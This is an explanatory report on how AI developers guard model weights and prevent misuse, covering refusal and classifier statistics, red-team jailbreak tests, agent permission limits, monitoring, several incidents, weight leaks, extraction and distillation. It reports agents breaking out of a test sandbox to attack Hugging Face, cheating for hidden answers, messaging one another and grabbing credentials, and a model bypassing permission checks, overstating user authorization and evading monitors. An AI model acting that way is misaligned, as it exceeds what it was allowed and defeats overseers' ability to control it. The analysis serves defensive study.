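Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests or steer them towards something safe. Anthropic tests this with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures the share of answers that don't facilitate the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports pre-release testing, puts that share at 94.67% when the model runs without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message). On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the system prompt includes safety instructions, and the share was 99.53%. With that prompt, the model also wrongly refused 0.34% of harmless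 but sensitive questions, compared with 0% without a system prompt.

These percentages depend on what the graders count as harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give a dose for injection, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly and flagged many such answers for their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A doctor who works with addicts might grade some of them differently.

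Jailbreaks are a harder test. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The choice of prompts may account for part of the gap. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it expected earlier models to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because the prompts were built to defeat those models.

A refusal rate of 91.5% gives weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to get past the model than others. But OpenAI accounts for persistence in another test, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across the attacker's whole budget of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.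 All these scores are for the model without the other safeguards that customers meet in practice.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that flags requests or answers that look harmful. It doesn't rely on the main model to recognise the danger, and the developer can retrain it without changing the main model's weights. The need for such protection grew in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

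*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of the classifiers for Anthropic's models. The name refers to the written rules, or "constitution", that define what the classifiers should block. In the paper's random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of inference, which is a lot for a company that serves millions of people.

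A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version with two stages. The first is a lightweight probe that monitors every exchange while the model is answering, and the second is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system refused 0.05% of real customer queries. The paper reports 3.5% extra computation, but relative to the previous generation of the system, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%. Testers found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a wide range of harmful answers. To succeed, they had to get answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

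Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards follow the same design. The probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and passes any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. The system combines the results from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the traffic. On most interfaces, a blocked cyber request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a customer whose harmless request was blocked still gets an answer.

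### Why two checks work better than one

Developers use two stages because harmful requests are rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model every day, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Now suppose that a second check examines only the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

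| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After both checks | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The second check removes about 9,900 false alarms but misses nine additional harmful conversations. Because it needs to run on only about one conversation in a thousand, the developer can use a slower and more capable model for it.

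The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning that a harmless conversation that sets off the first is no more likely than other harmless conversations to set off the second. This is optimistic, since a student's question about toxins might set off both for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of alarms would be real.

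The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to it. If false alarms send 10,000 harmless conversations a day to a slightly weaker model, some customers will be annoyed. If the developer closed accounts over the same alarms, it would ban thousands of honest customers every day. If people had to read each flagged conversation, the developer would need a large staff to find fewer than a hundred harmful ones. A broad check that takes little compute is therefore reasonable for choosing which model answers, but suspending an account requires much stronger evidence.

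### How well did the Fable safeguards work?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026 with a very wide safety margin. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, they would intervene in 500,000 of 10 million sessions, compared with the 5,000 refusals implied by *Constitutional Classifiers++* for 10 million queries. The two figures cover different models, subjects and units of use, but they show how much a developer's choice of margin can affect how often safeguards intervene.

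At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic said it did this to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. By August it had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, and in its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

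Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can also expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a change in the rule rather than better accuracy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all that an attacker has. Having the source code is a rough substitute for proof of who is asking. Anthropic accepts that the rule will block some people with an innocent reason to examine a compiled program.

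Testing of the safeguards has produced mostly reassuring results. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported. For Fable 5.1 it brought in three outside organisations:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four sessions produced one with help from a second, weaker model |
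| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker with 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful information on 2 questions, both dual-use |

The four sessions with a second model are the most interesting result. Anthropic notes that the other model supplied the critical steps and expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but this is an expectation rather than a measured comparison. A developer's safeguards also can't control what a user does with another company's model. Anthropic commissioned these tests and reported the results itself. It concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which seems about as much as a few weeks of testing can support.

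### Limits on agents

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its answer, so the developer has to limit what the agent can reach as well as filter its text. The developer can withhold tools or credentials that the task doesn't need, block most internet connections, run the agent in an isolated environment, and require a person to approve actions that would be hard to undo. For example, an agent that sorts a customer's invoices does not need permission to send payments, and without that permission, neither a mistake nor an attacker's instruction can make it send one.

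Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third among all AI security priorities, one place above confidential computing. They wanted permissions that are fine-grained, auditable and governed by policy. The ranking suggests that such frameworks were not yet well developed.

One reason for these limits is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so attacks succeeded about 18 times less often. The remaining 0.21% still matters for an agent that reads thousands of web pages, some of which an attacker may have written to target it.

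Limits also have to hold when the agent itself runs into them. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach these shortcuts in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, when an automated reviewer denied an action, Astra never tried to get around the denial. OpenAI later cautioned in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This caution matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

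OpenAI therefore added a monitor that covers every use of Astra with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that the monitoring has a "significant compute cost", without giving a number. It also warns that the checks may stop customers' legitimate long-running tasks, including some that appear unrelated to cybersecurity.

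### Monitoring an account's history

Some misuse is only visible across many requests. One question about a company's software is unremarkable, but a month of questions about how to enter different companies' networks is suspicious. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect this kind of misuse. It also expected the records to reduce false alarms.

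The earlier calculation shows why they might. Suppose account histories identify a group of users for whom one conversation in 100 is harmful, instead of one in 100,000. In 10,000 of their conversations, the first classifier would raise 95 true alarms and only about 10 false ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, but harm is much more common in the conversations it checks. OpenAI similarly applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them.

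This only works if someone keeps the records, which many businesses don't want their supplier to do. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data stays on cloud servers that the customer controls, and the customer does any human review by default. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which leaves no stored history to search for slow patterns of misuse.

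Reviewing old conversations also takes time, so it may identify an attacker only after the attack has begun. It complements the classifiers that act during a conversation but can't replace them.

### Suspension and repair

When a safeguard fails, the developer of a hosted model can close the account responsible, retrain a classifier, or withdraw the model. Anthropic did the last two in June 2026. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until 1 July. If it had known more about who held its accounts, it might have been able to cut off only some of them.

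The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Quick repairs typically have this side effect, because the developer can reliably stop an attack by blocking everything that resembles it, then spend the following months refining the classifier to allow harmless requests.

The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check. The company also said that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the repair and considered them extraordinarily strong.

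Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for deciding how urgently a jailbreak needs attention, with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. Unlike a theft of weights, which remains a theft however old the weights are, the same model output can stop counting as a significant failure on this scale.

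### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released together in September 2026, have identical weights but differ in the safeguards around them and in who may use them.

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The public | Vetted people and organisations, at first only in the US |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed | Allowed |
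| Writing exploits | Blocked; the request goes to a weaker model | Planned for members of a cyber verification programme |
| Professional biology research | Blocked; the request goes to a weaker model | Allowed for members of a life sciences verification programme |

The public and vetted users reach the same weights, but safeguards mean they get very different help with hacking. In a test with all safeguards off, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so these exploits would not necessarily work on an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic reports no cyber scores for Fable 5.1, but says that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests and sent the work to Opus 4.8, so that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like that older model.

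Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to anyone, but could not responsibly offer Mythos 5.1 to the public under its current policies. Safe use therefore depends on more than the weights, and Anthropic judges the safety of the whole deployment, including the users, classifiers, instructions, tools and monitoring.

The name "Mythos 5.1" also covers more than one deployment. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets looser biology safeguards, while all the others stay in place. The model also powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use the product without getting direct access to the model. A narrow product like this may be a better way to share a dangerous ability than vetting every user, at least where the legitimate task is as well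 defined as repairing code.

Some of a model's safety is in its weights, because refusal training changes them, and this makes some models safer than others in the same deployment. But safety also depends on the deployment. The system prompt on Claude.ai cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by about 90% without any change to its training. A model's safety score therefore means little unless the developer also states which safeguards were active and for which users.

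### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff sometimes need a model without its safeguards. Anthropic measured the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, because they would have hidden the risk. It also tested Fable 5.1's classifiers with an automated attacker built on a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards. This work makes the public product safer, but it also means that staff regularly use the least restricted versions inside the company, where customer vetting and public classifiers don't apply.

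The developer can still control who uses these versions and for what. It can give staff access for a named project and a limited period, keep the model away from the internet, and log what people ask it. RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code would also help by preventing any single engineer from switching off the classifiers.

Internal agents may be a bigger problem than internal users, because they often have broad permissions to read code, start other programs and use the company's computers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards for Astra's internal use as well as its release. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then had a period of restricted use before becoming widely available as coding agents. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened access to them, which also helps keep the weights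 confidential. It monitors all internal use with tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused projects that did not meet these rules until they complied.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These events made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish its assigned task. But a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 events in 10 million outputs, and a single event may cause serious damage if an internal agent has broad permissions.

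The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden side task without its monitor noticing in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason before acting and in 22% when it could not, even though Anthropic had recently switched to a stronger monitoring model. OpenAI likewise found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

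In these tests the researchers asked the models to hide things, so the results don't show that either model would do so unasked. They do mean that a developer can't rely on monitoring alone to make wide permissions safe. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on how AI models could attack the systems that host them fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Until that research is further along, withholding permissions that an agent doesn't need is more dependable than monitoring, because it works even when the monitor misses something.

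## Can one objective be met while the other fails?

Either objective can fail while the other holds. Spies have used a hosted model in real break-ins, with no reports that they copied its weights. People have also spread a model's weights without using any hosted service. The cases differ in what somebody copied, who had permission to do what, and which measure could have helped.

### A spying campaign run through customer accounts

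In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was using the model to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

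Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets, approved the step from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In a shorter announcement under the same title (2025), Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator accounted for about 1% to 14% of the total time. These figures fit the estimate, but time is a poor measure of who did the work, since an automatic scanner that runs all night also accounts for most of the hours.

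Security experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. An Ars Technica article, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), also covers the doubts. The sceptics accepted that AI speeds up jobs such as log analysis, but in their experience agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

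Some of Anthropic's own statements support the sceptics. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers also use. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The report includes no logs that would let outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure. By July 2026, agents were carrying out long intrusions with no human operator, so the general doubt about their abilities has not lasted, but this doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage for 2025.

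The exact percentage makes little difference to the two objectives. The group copied its victims' passwords and private data. Anthropic doesn't report any copying of Claude's weights, and the group didn't need them because its accounts already let it query the model. Even protecting the weights at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would not have slowed the attack.

Claude's trained refusals could have stopped the attack but failed, because the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing and each request looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic writes that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which suggests that watching an account's behaviour over time was the most useful safeguard here, though detection came too late for the confirmed victims. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.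 A ban ends access to the model but doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed on its access to those networks to other teams.

### An attack with no customer behind it

Checks on customers could not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Nobody had told them to attack the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking an internal test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without its production classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability.

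OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in a service they used to install software. They also left messages for one another in that service about what they had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that at Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform.

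The agents were looking for help with the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. But some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether a model found the answer by exploiting the intended flaw, and they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

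OpenAI had given the agents permission to attack the software in the test, but Hugging Face had given them none. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway, while others declined to take part. Whether an agent is authorized therefore depends on both what its developer allows and what the owner of the other system allows, and a developer can enforce only the first.

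#### Which safeguards could have stopped it?

OpenAI had relevant safeguards but had not applied them to this test. It later found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT can make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also concluded that its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

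That second finding probably overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident doesn't show how well it would have detected something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Axios, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

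Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the June alert or the week after 13 July, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

During that week, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and, according to Axios, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. OpenAI's account neither mentions nor rules out copying of its model weights. After the incident, the company quarantined the research model's weights and said it was tightening access to weights generally. The agents had been looking for test answers, but someone trying to steal weights would also want administrator access.

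The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running without safety filters. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' filters blocked the work because the records contained attack code. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines, according to The Record.

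### Outsiders who used a restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of testers, saying it was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

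Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The evidence Bloomberg saw makes the story credible, but Anthropic's statements don't confirm it, so the case should count as reported rather than established.

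If the report is right, the group could query the model without permission or possession of its weights. It reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so no known harm followed. Anthropic had limited access to the model to make its release safer, but that restriction failed, and a group with worse intentions would have had the same access.

Encrypting the weights or limiting outgoing data would not have kept these people out. Stronger identity checks at the vendor, or logs that linked every request to a named, approved person, might have. The contractor's role also shows why a developer should record exactly what each permission covers. Someone may have a valid reason to enter a vendor's system without having permission to use every model it can reach.

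### How have weights leaked?

In the two best-known leaks, people outside the company already had legitimate copies of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

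The Mistral customer had permission to hold its copy, and LLaMA probably leaked through an approved recipient too. Neither permission allowed publishing the weights. Better encryption on the developers' servers would not have helped, because the leaked copies were elsewhere. Mistral had watermarked its file, but a watermark doesn't stop people from downloading the model. The developers could have prevented both leaks by letting researchers and customers use the models only through an interface, though some research needs direct access to the weights.

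Neither leak required breaking into a developer's systems. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which is consistent with the two leaks if "theft" means taking weights from the organisation that guards them. Weight confidentiality fails whether weights are stolen or leaked, so counting only thefts understates how often it has failed.

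The record also leaves out any theft that nobody has discovered or that the victim has not disclosed. In the Mythos and Hugging Face cases in 2026, unauthorized users and misbehaving agents got close to frontier models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported copied weights in its public statements about these cases, but this is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

### What happens to the safeguards after a theft?

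Most safeguards run on the developer's servers around the model, and someone who copies only the weights leaves them behind.

| Safeguard | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and levels of access | The thief decides who may use the copy |
| System prompt | The thief writes a new one |
| Classifiers | They stay on the developer's servers, and the thief has no reason to run any |
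| Account monitoring | The developer can't see what people ask the copy |
| Suspension and repair | They work on the hosted model only |
| Limits on an agent's tools and permissions | The thief sets them |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but the thief can remove them with further training |

Published weights present nearly the same problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can't trace misuse of published weights to its source. They add that people can train the safeguards out of the model and share the altered version, so others don't have to repeat the work. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

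The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open-weight models. It concerns weights that a developer published on purpose, which anyone can download. A thief may instead keep the only stolen copy secret. Fewer people can then use the model, but defenders can't study the copy or even know that it exists.

The other difference is who ends up with the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements somewhat reduce the risk when a model is available to everyone, because most people can't do much with it, but they help less after a theft, since a group that can break into a frontier developer probably has the resources to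 use what it finds.

#### Why a theft undoes an earlier safety decision

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who plans to publish a model's weights should set stricter limits on its dangerous abilities, because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk of a hosted model. A developer can therefore reasonably host a model that would be too dangerous to publish.

A theft removes the safeguards the developer relied on when it decided to deploy the model. Somebody now holds a copy that has the same abilities and that the developer might never have agreed to release. Safety tests of the hosted service don't apply to this copy. Tests with all the safeguards off are a better guide, and developers already run them to find out what their models can do.

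The public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so someone who copied the weights from a Fable server would also have the weights of Mythos. The public product's servers therefore need security that matches the danger of the restricted product.

Losing an internal version of a model can be worse than losing the released one. A "helpful-only" version, which a developer keeps for testing, may not refuse harmful requests, and this would save a thief the work of removing refusals. Yet a developer might guard its main release closely and treat the test version as a temporary research file.

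### Copying a model through its answers

Two methods of copying part of a model by querying it fall between ordinary use and theft. Model extraction recovers some of the actual weights, while distillation trains another model to imitate the original's abilities. Both can work through the same API that customers use, without access to the weights file.

#### Extraction

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI production models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. They also found the width of the same layer in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered much of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

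Their method relies on a language model's final layer. The model represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, and the final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights with *V* rows and *h* columns to produce a score for each of *V* possible tokens. *V* is usually far larger than *h*, so the scores can't all vary independently. However many lists of scores somebody collects, they vary in at most *h* independent directions. Counting these directions reveals *h*, and the same data can reveal the table itself, apart from a choice of coordinates that the scores don't determine.

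The earlier layers don't have such a simple relation to the scores, so this method doesn't recover them. The final layer alone isn't enough to run the model, and in a large model it holds a small share of the weights. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 12,288, so its final layer holds about 618 million of its 175 billion weights, or 0.35%.

Extraction of this kind slightly breaches weight confidentiality. It doesn't directly threaten safe use, because the researchers got neither a working model nor harmful answers. The relevant defence was the API's design, which let customers learn too much about the scores behind each answer. OpenAI changed its API after the researchers reported the problem.

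#### Distillation

Distillation can produce a working model by training it on another model's answers to many questions. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, contained none of OpenAI's weights but followed instructions much better than the LLaMA model it started from.

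A distilled model mainly learns the subjects and skills covered by the questions put to the original model, and it may be much weaker elsewhere. Its developer still needs a model to start from and the computing power to train it. The new model doesn't come with the original's classifiers or account monitoring, and it learns to refuse harmful requests only if the training data teaches it to. Distillation therefore copies less than stealing the weights would, but it can still put a dangerous ability outside the original developer's control.

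In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distil Claude. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Both companies were making claims about competitors, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind those claims. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese developers' models improved.

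Such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach through ordinary work. A developer that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern, so it has to look for many accounts that send similar questions, are paid for in similar ways or behave as if one organisation controls them.

A limit on outgoing data, one of the main defences against weight theft, helps very little against distillation. Suppose each of the 16 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes per token. The total would be 64 GB, or about five days of ChatGPT's output by Sella Nevo's estimate for 2024. Spread over several months, this would be a small part of a popular service's traffic, and it would consist of answers the service is meant to send.

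The permissions are also less clear than in an ordinary theft. The service accepts the questions and returns the answers, so access controls may work as designed. But a developer may forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and a customer who opens accounts under false identities knows the developer would otherwise have refused them. A team that guards only the servers holding the weights would have no intrusion to detect. The measures that can help are those that support safe use, including identity checks, account monitoring and suspension.

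### How does each objective depend on the other?

| Case | Did the weights stay secret? | Did the hosted model stay in safe use? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | No copying reported | No |
| Hugging Face incident | No copying reported | No |
| Mythos Preview | No copying reported | No known harm, but unapproved people reportedly had access |
| LLaMA and Mistral leaks | No | The leaked copies were outside any hosted service |
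| Extraction from OpenAI models | All but one layer of each model | Yes, since researchers did it without causing harm |
| Distillation of Claude | Yes | No direct harm reported, but some abilities may have spread |

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent its misuse. In the GTG-1002 campaign, attackers used Claude to do much of the work of real intrusions, though no one has reported that its weights were stolen. A developer could meet every requirement of SL5 and still let a similar group use the model through an account.

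The developer needs weight confidentiality for lasting control over how people use the model. Every safeguard outside the weights depends on requests passing through the developer's systems, and requests to a stolen copy don't pass through them.

Keeping the weights secret isn't enough even to keep control of a model's abilities. Another company can use distillation to copy some of them into its own model without obtaining the weights. The developer loses less than it would from a theft of the weights, but it would not notice the loss if it checked only for leaked files.

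Safe use can continue for some time even when weight security is weak. A developer with excellent classifiers and a badly guarded data centre may have a spotless record of preventing misuse simply because nobody has stolen the weights yet. If the chance of a theft were 10% each year, the chance of avoiding one would be 73% over three years and 59% over five. The 10% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, and the developer's records of customer use would not reveal it.

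A developer's records of safe use might show no problems even after the model's weights are stolen. The hosted model would still refuse requests for exploits while the thief used the stolen copy to write them elsewhere. The harm would not be a failure of safe use, which concerns the model on the developer's own servers, but it would be just as serious for the victims. A developer therefore can't show that a model is under control by reporting on safe use alone.

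The theft of a model's weights matters less once open-weight models are as capable as the stolen one. But by then, the developer will usually have a newer model whose weights it still needs to protect.

A failure of safe use can also lead to a theft of weights. After attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure with no outside intruder involved. If agents like these tried to find weights, on their own or at a customer's direction, the first sign of a theft might be a safeguard failing on the developer's own model. A security team that watched only for outside intruders could miss it.

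## How do company policies and laws treat the two objectives?

Most policies and laws on frontier AI contain duties about both guarding weights and harmful use, but they often call both "security". The three best-known company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025. All three use thresholds, which means the company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and sets out the protections a model needs once it has that capability.

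| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers weight security? | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Any "critical capability level" for misuse or AI research |
| What triggers safeguards on use? | The same abilities, and heavy reliance on AI systems that could carry out sabotage | "High" ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | The same levels |
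| Can the two differ in strength for one capability? | Yes, but one argument has to cover both | Yes, and one capability triggers security alone | Yes, since each has its own test |
| Does the policy cover internal use? | Yes, mainly for sabotage and automated research | Yes, for large-scale use at "High" cyber ability, and for everything at "Critical" | Yes, for large-scale use of models that speed up AI research |
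| Does it cite RAND's levels? | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | No | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |

### What triggers each duty?

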